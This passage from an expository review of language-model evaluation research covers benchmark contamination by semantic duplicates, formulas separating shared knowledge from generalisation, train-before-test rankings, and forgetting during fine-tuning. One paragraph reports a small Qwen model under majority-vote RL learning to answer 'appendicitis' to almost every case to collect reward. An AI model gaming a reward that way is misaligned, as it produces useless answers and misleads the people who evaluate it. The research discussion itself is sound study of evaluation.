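To test whether duplicates raise scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each benchmark in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B Instruct on duplicates of the items in one half, and tested it on the original items of both. They call the duplicated half "seen" and the other "unseen". They also tested the model on a control benchmark, a separate test in roughly the same domain.

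The researchers made the semantic duplicates themselves. Each MuSR mystery comes from a logic tree that fixes the clues and the culprit, so they could generate a new story from the same tree, either as it was or after changing branches that don't affect the solution. For ZebraLogic, they paraphrased the puzzles, shuffled the clues and swapped categories, such as colours for shapes. For MBPP, they reworded the problems and wrote alternative solutions. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the chains of thought for the model to imitate.

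The table shows accuracy in per cent. "Similar non-duplicates" are the items from Olmo 3's fine-tuning data with the highest embedding similarity to the benchmark.

| Benchmark (control) | Training data | Seen half | Unseen half | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (TrueDetective) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates, three versions | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3–29.8 |
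| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 65.3–68.6 | 25.1–26.7 |
| ZebraLogic (ARC-Challenge) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| | Paraphrased, shuffled and swapped | 28.0 | 28.4 | 50.4 |
| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 22.9 | – |
| MBPP (HumanEval) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |
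| | Similar non-duplicates | – | 48.8 | 53.1 |

On MuSR, training on duplicates of 125 mysteries raised accuracy by about 20 points, both on those mysteries and on the 125 that had no duplicates in the training data. The control score barely changed. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the gains extend to new items from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

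Duplicates of the seen half are in-distribution training data for the unseen half. Fine-tuning on such data normally raises scores, and part of the gain on the unseen half may come from familiarity with the test's format. The gain is a problem because people read a MuSR score as a measure of general reasoning, assuming the model hasn't been trained on MuSR questions.

Accuracy also depended on the quality of the worked answers, and reached only about 82% with GPT-4.1 mini as the teacher. The student model therefore learned some of the teacher's skill at this kind of mystery from the duplicates, along with the content of the test.

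On ZebraLogic, by contrast, exact copies raised accuracy on both halves, but semantic duplicates had almost no effect, and the version with all three changes lowered accuracy by nearly nine points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that the combined changes made the puzzles and their worked solutions too different from the originals. Training on similar non-duplicates lowered accuracy even more, possibly because many of the high-similarity texts in the corpus were logic puzzles far easier than ZebraLogic's.

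On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied problems, as one would expect from memorisation. Semantic duplicates appeared to help with both the duplicated half of the problems and the unseen half, but the seven-point gain on the unseen half is within the noise, because its 95% interval extends more than nine points either way if one treats the two scores as independent. The 11.7-point gain on HumanEval is just large enough to stand out from the noise. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues guessed in an earlier draft of *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026) that the MBPP duplicates were varied enough to require some real generalisation.

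### Weak controls

The HumanEval result counts against the claim that the gains are shallow. HumanEval is the only one of the three control benchmarks that resembles its target and is within the model's abilities. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so a modest improvement in reasoning about mysteries might not have shown up. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, which there is little reason to expect logic puzzles to help with. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call the flat scores only weak evidence against transfer.

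The comparison with similar non-duplicates has its own weakness on MuSR. Nothing in the fine-tuning data resembled a MuSR mystery, and the closest match had a cosine similarity of only about 0.4. Training on these items therefore shows little about the effect of training on similar material. A better comparison would use new murder mysteries with different logic and the same style of worked answer.

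Prior contamination complicates the results on ZebraLogic and MBPP. Olmo 3 Instruct had already trained on exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, so many of the "unseen" puzzles weren't new to it. Its training data also contained semantic duplicates of every MBPP problem. If a model has already gained most of the benefit of such data, adding more may raise its score less than it would for an uncontaminated model, and the experiment would understate the effect. The effect was largest on MuSR, the benchmark least complicated by prior contamination.

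### A more realistic dose

Developers don't usually fine-tune general-purpose models only on duplicates of one benchmark, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested duplicates mixed with ordinary training data. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are semantic duplicates of any given MBPP problem. At that rate, they replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with semantic duplicates of MuSR mysteries, four for each of the 125 mysteries in the seen half. For comparison, one run used no duplicates and another used exact copies.

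The table gives accuracy on the unseen half after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Before training | Clean data | With semantic duplicates | With exact duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 49.8% | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 51.2% | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 55.1% | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates raised scores by 10 to 11 points over the clean run in all three models, and each increase was statistically significant. They were also harder to detect than exact copies. With exact copies, Qwen3.5 scored 100% on the seen half and 75.0% on the unseen half, an obvious sign of memorisation. With semantic duplicates, it scored 77.6% and 74.7%.

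The Olmo 3 result is weaker than it looks. Halfway through training, the clean run scored 57.4% on the unseen half, slightly ahead of the contaminated run, but it then fell to 51.0%. Measured against that final score, the duplicates raised the score by 11 points. Measured against the clean run's halfway score, they raised it by only 5. The Qwen models' clean runs didn't decline between the two measurements, so their results don't have this problem.

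The rate may also not reflect natural training data. It comes from MBPP, whose simple tasks are common in code, while MuSR had no duplicates in the corpus. Even for MBPP the estimate seems high, although Spiesberger and colleagues consider it conservative. If each of the 257 problems in the test set had duplicates at that rate, the duplicates would make up about a tenth of all training examples, unless many examples duplicated several problems at once. The experiment shows that a 5% share of benchmark-like data can raise scores on items with no duplicates, but how often real training data contains such a share is less certain.

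### Comparing models when the data overlaps

Inflated scores don't necessarily make comparisons between models wrong. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, ranked 47 public models, all now several generations old, on four benchmarks in their original wording and again on paraphrases of the same questions. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.997. The correlation between the original ranking and one based on newly generated questions was 0.972. If every model has had about the same exposure to a benchmark, all the scores rise together and the order stays the same.

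In fine-tuning experiments, the training data is often what differs between the baseline run and the intervention, so duplicates may not raise both runs' scores equally. A new dataset that contains more duplicates of the ID test than of the OOD test would widen the gap between ID and OOD scores even if the model generalised no differently.

Detecting the problem from scores alone is hard. Xiao and Cheng's main method flags models that do better on a benchmark's original wording than on paraphrases. It caught 75% of the models deliberately trained on the original test questions but none of those trained on paraphrases. Testing on newly generated questions did reveal the models trained on paraphrases, because they were far more accurate on the paraphrases than on the new questions. Even this comparison might fail on MuSR, where accuracy rose just as much on mysteries without duplicates.

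Another approach is to correct the scores. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) uses planted test items to estimate how much exposure has inflated a model's results. In simulations, the corrected scores were much closer to the truth than the raw ones, but the simulations so far cover only exact copies. Krishna and colleagues suggest the simpler precaution of keeping whole subjects out of the training set, so that all the questions about sport, for example, appear only in the test.

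### Is it wrong to train on everything?

Some people would object that none of this matters much, because if developers can bring every common task into the training distribution, a model will be useful whether or not it could have done those tasks without training on them. A programmer who wants to flatten a list doesn't care how many similar functions the model saw in training.

Spiesberger and colleagues accept that this is a valid goal, but they argue that developers who pursue it should say openly that they have abandoned the usual separation of training and test data. They add that even perfect interpolation between familiar examples may not be equivalent to OOD generalisation in practice. They also warn against reading their results as a debunking of language models, since they claim that benchmark gains are partly shallow, not illusory.

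Both sides can be right, because they use test scores for different purposes. A gain from soft contamination is real for someone whose work resembles the benchmark, and it should carry over to that work. But the same score overstates how well the model will handle kinds of problems that are absent from its training data, by an amount that is hard to estimate without access to that data.

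## Why one training change moves the two scores by different amounts

Most test sets contain some questions that a model can answer with facts or methods from its training data, and some that require more than that. Duplicate questions are an extreme case of the first kind. The ID test usually has a larger share of the first kind, so a training change that helps with those questions mainly raises the ID score. A change that helps with the other questions has more effect on the OOD score.

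### A simple model of the two scores

Suppose that a model can answer a share $s$ of the test items from shared knowledge, meaning facts, answers or solution methods that the training data contains and the test items also need. Let $k$ be its accuracy on those items and $r$ its accuracy on the rest. Then

$$A = s \cdot k + (1 - s) \cdot r$$

This is only a weighted average, so it holds for any test. It becomes a model of the two scores if we also assume that $k$ and $r$ are the same in both tests and only $s$ differs.

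For an invented example, let $s$ be 0.7 in the ID test and 0.1 in the OOD test. If $k = 0.95$ and $r = 0.4$, ID accuracy is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.4, or 78.5%. The table shows the effect of an intervention that raises either $r$ or $k$.

| Intervention | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ rises from 0.4 to 0.6 ($k$ = 0.95) | 78.5% → 84.5% | 45.5% → 63.5% | 33 → 21 |
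| $k$ rises from 0.85 to 0.95 ($r$ = 0.4) | 71.5% → 78.5% | 44.5% → 45.5% | 27 → 33 |

When $r$ rises by 20 points, the OOD score rises by 18 points but the ID score by only 6, because $r$ applies to just 30% of the ID test and the rest depends on shared knowledge. A researcher who had only the ID test might decide that the intervention wasn't worthwhile. When $k$ rises by 10 points, the ID score rises by 7 points and the OOD score by 1. Both gains come entirely from shared knowledge, and the model is no better at questions that go beyond its training data.

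Some gains reported in RL research may be of this kind. Some studies found that Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematics benchmarks even when the rewards were random or wrong. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out that the effect seldom appears in other models, such as Llama, and argues that Qwen2.5's pretraining data probably contained benchmark problems. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so it is very unlikely to have taught the models new methods, but it might have made them more likely to produce memorised answers.

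Under the same assumptions, the gap has a simple form:

$$G = (s_{\text{ID}} - s_{\text{OOD}})(k - r)$$

The gap therefore shrinks when $r$ rises and widens when $k$ rises. It also depends on $s$, which new training data can change. If extra data covers another tenth of the ID test, $s_{\text{ID}}$ goes from 0.7 to 0.8 and, with $k$ fixed at 0.95 and $r$ at 0.4, the ID score rises by 5.5 points.

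We can infer the cause from the two gains only if we know $s$. With shares of 0.7 and 0.1, the ID gain of 7 points and the OOD gain of 1 point mean that $k$ rose by 10 points and $r$ stayed the same. If the OOD share were 0.4, the same gains would mean that $k$ rose by 13 points and $r$ fell by 7, so the model would have got worse at questions outside its training data. Measuring $s$ takes something like the hand-checking that Lewis and colleagues did for paraphrased questions, and even that would miss questions that share a method with training questions without paraphrasing them.

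### Where the assumptions fail

The assumption that $r$ is equal in both tests is often false. OOD questions may be longer or harder than ID questions, in which case the two scores differ even if the training data covers the same share of both tests.

Sometimes $k$ and $r$ move together. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on semantic duplicates of half of MuSR, accuracy also rose on the other half.

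Fine-tuning can also lower $k$. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, which covers small models and one mathematics benchmark, reports that SFT can reduce test scores by overwriting memorised test problems. The lower score would then be less inflated by memorisation, and the drop could hide an improvement in $r$.

Having the right items in the training data doesn't guarantee a high $k$, either. Ettinger and colleagues found all of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in some of the data for Olmo 3, yet the model scored higher on GSM8K when they removed the leaked problems. They cite an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked problems were in a different format from the test.

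Removing overlap can also have mixed effects. The Olmo 3 filter removed more than 60,000 training examples for DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Ettinger and colleagues note that lower scores after such filtering could reflect less memorisation or the loss of useful training. In the formula, the filter might have lowered $s$, $k$ or $r$.

Finally, many questions don't belong wholly to either group. For example, the training data only partly covers a question that combines two facts if it contains just one of them. The formula is therefore better for considering possible explanations than for estimating how much of a particular gain came from shared knowledge.

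### Training on known and unknown facts

Experiments on factual questions provide real data for trying the formula. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when fine-tuning teaches a model facts it didn't learn in pretraining. The experiments used PaLM 2-S, a Google model, and EntityQuestions, a dataset of short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

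To find out which questions the model could already answer, they prompted it with each question using ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question in total. They classed a fact as unknown if none of the 170 was right, which was the case for 36% of the facts. They then built training sets of 6,142 questions with different proportions of unknown facts.

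The ID test contained new questions about the 12 relations in the training data, such as where a place is or whom someone married. The OOD test covered seven other relations, such as who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues had set aside another 12 relations but dropped five that were too close to the training data. For example, knowing where someone was born might help a model answer where they died.

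Higher proportions of unknown facts lowered both scores, by up to 14 points on the ID test and up to 6 on the OOD test. Most of the drop came late in training. After five to ten passes through the data, the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown examples made almost no difference to accuracy. After 50 passes, it had learned all the examples, and the unknown ones clearly reduced accuracy.

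Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a linear equation for accuracy, in per cent:

$$A = \beta_0 + \beta_{\text{kn}} \frac{N_{\text{kn}}}{|D|} + \beta_{\text{unk}} \frac{N_{\text{unk}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{kn}}$ and $N_{\text{unk}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown training examples that the model has learned, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. The three coefficients were 36.9, 7.3 and −8.3 for the ID test, and 36.2, 3.2 and −3.0 for the OOD test.

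According to this equation, a model that has learned a training set of only known facts scores 44.2% on the ID test and 39.4% on the OOD test. With only unknown facts, the scores fall to 28.6% and 33.2%, and the generalisation gap goes from 4.8 points to −4.6.

### Why the ID score fell further

No subject or answer appeared in both the training and test sets, so the larger ID loss can't come from shared facts. The mixture formula also applies if we divide the test into questions the base model could already answer and questions it couldn't. Let $s$ now be the share of known questions, $k$ the accuracy on them and $r$ the accuracy on unknown questions.

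In the ID test, $s$ was 0.67. For a model trained only on unknown facts, $k$ fell from about 56% at its best checkpoint to 37% after 50 passes, while $r$ rose from 0.6% to 3.2%, so overall accuracy dropped from 37.5% to 25.8%. Nearly all the lost accuracy was on facts the model knew before this training.

In the OOD test, $s$ was 0.65, almost the same as in the ID test. If $k$ and $r$ had been equal in both tests, the two scores should have fallen by about the same amount. They didn't, so the assumption of equal accuracies must be wrong here. Training must have reduced accuracy on known facts more when the question was of a type in the training data. The ID test shared question types with the training data but no facts.

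A follow-up paper, *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), suggests that learning new facts can make a model less accurate on facts it already knew. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B on a mixture of known and unknown facts and tested it on other facts it had known well. Accuracy on these peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts. There was no such fall when the training data contained only known facts.

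Kaplan and colleagues then taught the model invented facts. Teaching it that "Bergadena", a made-up name that sounds like a city, is in Greece caused errors about real cities such as Milan. When they used random identifiers instead of names, even a million new facts caused almost no errors. They conclude that new facts mainly interfere with stored facts about similar things.

That would help explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, since questions of the same type tend to be about similar things. This is an inference, though, because Kaplan and colleagues tested only facts from the relations used in training.

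Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss to about 2 points by adding a penalty for moving away from the model's earlier output probabilities. The model still learned nearly as many new facts as it did without the penalty.

### How the effect fades with distance

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, extended the comparison to test sets at different distances from the training data. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on either known or unknown facts from EntityQuestions. Their "factuality gap" is the accuracy of the model trained on known facts minus that of the model trained on unknown facts, on the same test. (Unlike the generalisation gap, it compares two models.)

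The table shows this difference in percentage points at the end of training. Similarity is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of each test set and those of the ID test set.

| Test set | Similarity to ID test | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID test | – | 13.7 | 16.5 |
| Other questions from EntityQuestions | 0.86 | 7.7 | 9.3 |
| PopQA, another set of short factual questions | 0.82 | 8.3 | 7.2 |
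| MMLU | 0.55 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The advantage of training on known facts persisted on the two similar test sets and nearly disappeared on MMLU. This agrees with the earlier finding that the choice of facts affects ID scores most. The result doesn't show that distance in meaning is the reason, because MMLU is also multiple-choice, while the other tests require the model to produce the answer. A difference near zero could also mean that both kinds of training lowered MMLU scores equally, and only a comparison with the base model could rule that out.

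Gong and colleagues also found that a better prompt could remove most of the difference. They compared Llama models from earlier in training, whose ID scores were 28.3% after training on unknown facts and 40.3% after training on known ones. Adding worked examples and reasoning steps to the prompt raised the scores to 41.6% and 43.5%. The worked examples didn't contain the answers, so the model trained on unknown facts must still have stored many facts that it failed to produce when asked directly.

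This result somewhat overstates how much the prompts narrow the difference, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported the one that worked best for the model trained on unknown facts. For models both trained and tested on MMLU questions, worked examples widened the difference from 2.6 to 12.8 points.

### Familiarity with the test's format

If a few examples in the prompt can add 13 points, a model's score must depend partly on how familiar the model is with the kind of question. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) studied this dependence across 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They use "training on the test task" to mean any practice that brings knowledge of the evaluation tasks into training. For instance, developers might add question-and-answer data to pretraining, or choose pretraining data by its effect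 on benchmark scores. Neither practice requires actual test items, and Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues don't consider training on the test task cheating.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to describe such practices around then. With the same pretraining compute, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned all the models on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, leaving a small difference that was not statistically significant.

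Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' most convincing evidence comes from changing the test format. The benchmarks ARC and HellaSwag normally use a cloze format, in which the evaluator compares the probabilities that the model gives to the text of each possible answer. Newer models had no significant advantage in this format, but they moved well ahead of older ones when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does. Converting MMLU to the cloze format removed the newer models' lead. The questions and the facts they required were the same in both formats, so memorised test items are unlikely to explain the lead.

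The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems teaches a model a good deal of mathematics as well as the format. Equal scores after training therefore don't prove that the models were equally able before it.

Format affects accuracy differently from shared facts, because the wrong format can make the answer to any question unscorable. Let $f$ be the share of questions the model answers in a form the test can score, and $c$ its accuracy on those. Overall accuracy is then $A = f \cdot c$. If fine-tuning raises $f$ from 0.45 to 0.9, accuracy rises by 36 points on a test with $c = 0.8$ but by only 9 on one with $c = 0.2$. Learning the format can therefore widen the gap between ID and OOD accuracy even when both tests use the same format, because the OOD questions are harder.

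A shared format can also make generalisation look better than it is. A model that has only learned to put its final answer where the checker reads it will improve on every benchmark with the same checker, including those its developers call OOD. If the OOD test uses different instructions, the benefit may disappear, and a model trained on one fixed prompt, as in some puzzle experiments, may even do worse.

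### Train before test

As a remedy, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same task-specific fine-tuning before the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied this method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They compared the model rankings from each pair of benchmarks using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average tau was 0.52 when they tested the models as they were and 0.76 after equal fine-tuning, with an increase for 274 of the 276 pairs. Much of the disagreement between ordinary benchmark rankings therefore seems to come from differences in the models'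 preparation.

The method might also change developers' behaviour. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a theoretical study of developers who compete for rank, proves that under mild conditions the competition has a single stable outcome with this kind of evaluation, in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality.

But a score after fine-tuning measures a model's potential, which matters to someone who wants to adapt it to a new task. Someone who intends to use the model unchanged should care whether it can handle the format now, and Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping direct evaluation for this purpose. The fine-tuning is also expensive, and many tasks have no suitable training data.

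### Do gains from reasoning training survive?

The same idea can test whether fine-tuning for reasoning does more than make a model familiar with the task. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) compares the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various groups had fine-tuned for mathematics. The fine-tuned versions' published scores were 27 points higher on average.

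Wang and Heckel prepared every model with two stages of RL, because the results of supervised fine-tuning depend too much on the data for it to be a fair common preparation. When the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from one of four reasoning datasets, its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. In the first stage of RL, the model trains on a single problem with a known answer. In the second, it trains on the benchmark's own questions without their answers. It writes 32 solutions to each question, and those that reach the most common answer are rewarded.

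After this preparation, the 27-point advantage almost disappeared, and the base model did better than several of the fine-tuned versions. The pattern was similar for Llama 3.2 3B on MATH500, where the base model had a published score of 0.6% and a version fine-tuned with RL had 50.0%. After preparation, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the lead shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8.

(The published scores come from other papers, and Wang and Heckel ran their own tests with a limit of 3,072 tokens per answer. Different conditions may explain part of the change, including the fine-tuned Llama model's small decline.)

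Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task more than better reasoning. But their preparation is itself RL on mathematics problems. Its second stage involves about 38,000 sampled solutions, and a model could learn to reason better from them as well as learn the format. If so, the base model caught up because it received the same sort of training as the models it was compared with.

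One of their own experiments gives this objection some support. Training on the single problem raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's accuracy on MATH500 by less than the majority-vote stage did alone. If the model had lacked only the format, training on one problem should have provided most of the benefit.

Wang and Heckel checked whether models were overfitting to the test questions. They trained on half of MATH500 and found nearly the same accuracy on the other half. But both halves come from the same distribution, so the result doesn't show whether the models improved at reasoning in general or only at MATH500 problems. Testing the prepared base model and the fine-tuned models it was compared with on a different kind of reasoning problem would be more informative.

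The case for hidden ability is stronger in medicine. On a benchmark that asks for one of four diagnoses from a patient's records, Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9%, which is below chance. After preparation with only four labelled cases and the majority-vote stage, it scored 42.3%. MedGemma-3-4B, a medical model, went from 69.4% to 86%. Four cases can't teach much medicine, so the models probably had much of the knowledge already. (The labelled cases were essential, though. Without them, a small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" to almost everything, since unanimous answers earn the full reward.)

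DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on the written solutions of a much stronger model, still kept a consistent lead over the base model after both had received the same preparation. Wang and Heckel suggest that this kind of distillation can add reasoning ability that practice with the task doesn't. Their method also has limits, because majority voting works poorly for code, where two correct programs may look different.

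*How2Everything* (2026) also reports gains from RL that are hard to attribute to format. The task was to write step-by-step instructions for practical goals, and a language model judged the results. The researchers took copies of Olmo 3 7B from different points in pretraining and gave each the same SFT followed by RL. SFT added about 3 to 5 points to every copy. The gain from RL grew from 3.6 points for a copy taken 10% of the way through pretraining to 20.3 points for the finished base model.

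RL probably didn't mainly teach the format, because every copy had already been through SFT, which should have taught most of it. The researchers give a different reason, that if RL had mainly taught the format, the less trained copies should have benefited about as much. This doesn't quite follow, because in the formula $A = f \cdot c$ the same improvement in format raises $A$ more for a more capable model.

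## How fine-tuning can erode abilities outside the training data

A language model uses the same weights for every task, so an update that improves its answers to one kind of question can change its answers to others. If the fine-tuning data contains none of those other questions, the training objective does not penalise the model for answering them worse. In-distribution accuracy can then rise while out-of-distribution accuracy falls, sometimes below that of the base model. Researchers call this loss of earlier abilities catastrophic forgetting.

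### Feature distortion in image models

One of the clearest explanations of how fine-tuning erodes abilities comes from older work on image classifiers. The lower layers of a classifier turn an image into features, a list of numbers that describes it, and a final layer, the head, turns the features into a label. A new task has new labels, so it needs a new head, which usually starts with random weights. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of training the model on the new task. Full fine-tuning updates the head and the lower layers together, while linear probing freezes the lower layers and trains only the head.

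They analysed a linear version of the problem, in which the prediction for an input $x$ is $v^\top B x$. The matrix $B$ computes the features and the vector $v$ is the head. If training minimises the squared error over examples $(x_i, y_i)$, the gradient for the features is

$$\nabla_B L = 2 \sum_i (v^\top B x_i - y_i)\, v\, x_i^\top$$

Every term contains a training input $x_i$, so training changes $B$ only along directions that the training inputs span. The features of an input at right angles to all of them do not change. But the same head applies to every input, and as it adapts to the changed features during training, it stops fitting the unchanged ones. Kumar and colleagues call this feature distortion.

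In a simple invented example, the correct output is $2x_1 + 2x_2$ and the single pretrained feature is $x_1 + x_2$, so a head of 2 is right for every input. In the training data, $x_2$ is always 0. Linear probing still learns a head of 2. Full fine-tuning starts with a head of 0 and raises both the head and the feature's weight on $x_1$ until their product is 2, with the head at about 1.25 and the weight at about 1.60. The weight on $x_2$ stays at 1, so the model now computes about $2x_1 + 1.25x_2$. Its output is correct on the training data but more than a third too low on inputs where only $x_2$ is nonzero.

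Training the head first and then the whole model avoids the problem. In the example, the head already equals 2 when joint training begins, so there is no error left to correct and the features don't move.

The proof assumes that the pretrained features are nearly ideal for both ID and OOD inputs, that some OOD inputs lie in directions the training data doesn't cover, that the new head starts far from the right one, and that training takes infinitely small steps. Under these conditions, full fine-tuning does worse than linear probing on OOD inputs throughout training, so stopping early doesn't help. When the features are imperfect, full fine-tuning does better on ID inputs because it can adjust them.

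Kumar and colleagues then tested real image models on ten OOD test sets. The table gives average accuracy.

| Method | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Full fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than linear probing on the ID tests but about 7 points lower on the OOD tests. It beat linear probing on only two OOD test sets, both close imitations of the ID data. Even when the researchers used OOD accuracy to decide when to stop training, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

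Direct measurements of the features support the theory less strongly. On one dataset, full fine-tuning moved the features of ID images by an average distance of 0.0188 and those of OOD images by 0.0167. ID features moved further, as the theory predicts, but OOD features clearly don't stay fixed in a real network.

The argument also doesn't transfer directly to language models. The proof depends on an output layer that starts out poorly matched to the features, but a language model normally keeps its pretrained output layer during fine-tuning, and this layer already fits the features. The more general point still applies, since training data constrains a model's behaviour only on inputs that resemble that data.

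### Robustness that appears and then vanishes

A year earlier, *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* tracked image models' effective robustness during training. Effective robustness is the amount by which OOD accuracy exceeds what ID accuracy predicts. In pretrained models, it rose during fine-tuning, peaked, and then shrank. By the time training converged, it had disappeared on ImageNetV2, a re-creation of the ImageNet test set, but some remained on two other test sets. Larger and more varied pretraining datasets produced higher peaks, while models trained from scratch never had much effective robustness.

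This is milder than forgetting, because OOD accuracy itself kept rising. The researchers tried several ways to keep effective robustness high, but none worked at high ID accuracy.

### A peak and decline in language models

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, found a peak in language models too, but OOD accuracy itself fell afterwards. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen 2.5 7B on General Points, a game of making 24 from four playing cards, and tested OOD accuracy by changing the values of the face cards.

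During supervised fine-tuning, Llama's out-of-distribution accuracy peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and Qwen's at checkpoint 120 of 800. Both then declined, while in-distribution accuracy kept improving and loss on in-distribution test items kept falling, so someone watching only those results would have had no reason to stop training.

Much of the early rise in OOD accuracy came from learning the answer format. In the log of the first 150 checkpoints, which appears to be Llama's, 80% of the steps at checkpoint 10 had an invalid format and OOD accuracy was zero. By checkpoint 30, only 1% were invalid and accuracy was 10.3%. It was 12.4% at checkpoint 50 and 17.5% at checkpoint 140, counting a problem as solved if any of up to six attempts succeeded. Jin and colleagues attribute the rise after checkpoint 50 to better arithmetic, but with 234 test problems, that rise is within the noise and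 the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

The decline is also measured from the best SFT checkpoint, not from the base model, which followed the task's instructions poorly. Even so, the damage extended beyond the game. The table averages the scores that Jin and colleagues report on five general benchmarks, including ARC-Challenge and MMLU-Pro.

| Model | SFT checkpoint with best OOD accuracy | End of SFT | After RL |
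|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 55.6% | 45.4% | 51.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 70.2% | 67.2% | 68.6% |

Llama's score on commonsense questions, for instance, fell from 81% to 62% and then rose to 69%. All the individual scores are whole numbers, which suggests that each benchmark had only about 100 questions. If so, Qwen's changes may be due to chance, but Llama's ten-point fall is too large for that.

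RL after SFT restored part of the lost OOD accuracy on the card game, at a small cost in ID accuracy. For Llama, it did so only when it started between about checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where ID accuracy was roughly 40 to 80%. Jin and colleagues suggest that RL needs a balance of successes and failures to learn from. In their experiments it never beat the best SFT checkpoint, so they think the popular claim that SFT memorises while RL generalises rests on comparing RL with an SFT model that was already past its best. (The decline isn't always permanent, since longer training has reversed it in some mathematics experiments.)

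One proposed reason why RL helps is that it rewards any correct equation. Four cards often allow several, but the SFT loss rewards only the one in the training data and lowers the probability of the others.

### Rotated directions in the weights

To locate the change inside the models, Jin and colleagues used singular value decomposition, which writes a weight matrix as

$$W = U \Sigma V^\top$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$, called singular vectors, are the directions along which the matrix acts, and the singular values in $\Sigma$ are how strongly it acts along them. The researchers restored one component at a time in the fine-tuned models from an earlier checkpoint.

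Restoring the singular values made almost no difference. In Llama, restoring the singular vectors of the first ten and last five layers to those of the best OOD checkpoint recovered some OOD accuracy, but doing so for the first 30 layers badly reduced ID accuracy. Qwen's OOD accuracy hardly changed. Jin and colleagues conclude that the rotation of singular vectors is the key mechanism behind the loss and recovery.

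The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The singular values had barely changed during training, so restoring the old singular vectors restores nearly the whole old matrix, which should bring back the old behaviour. In one layer where Jin and colleagues measured the rotation from the starting model, the curves for SFT and RL overlapped. The amount of rotation therefore can't explain why SFT lost OOD accuracy and RL restored it, and the researchers acknowledge that the exact mechanism is unresolved.

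### RL's Razor

Another approach ignores the weights and measures how much the model's answers have changed. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two probability distributions $p$ and $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

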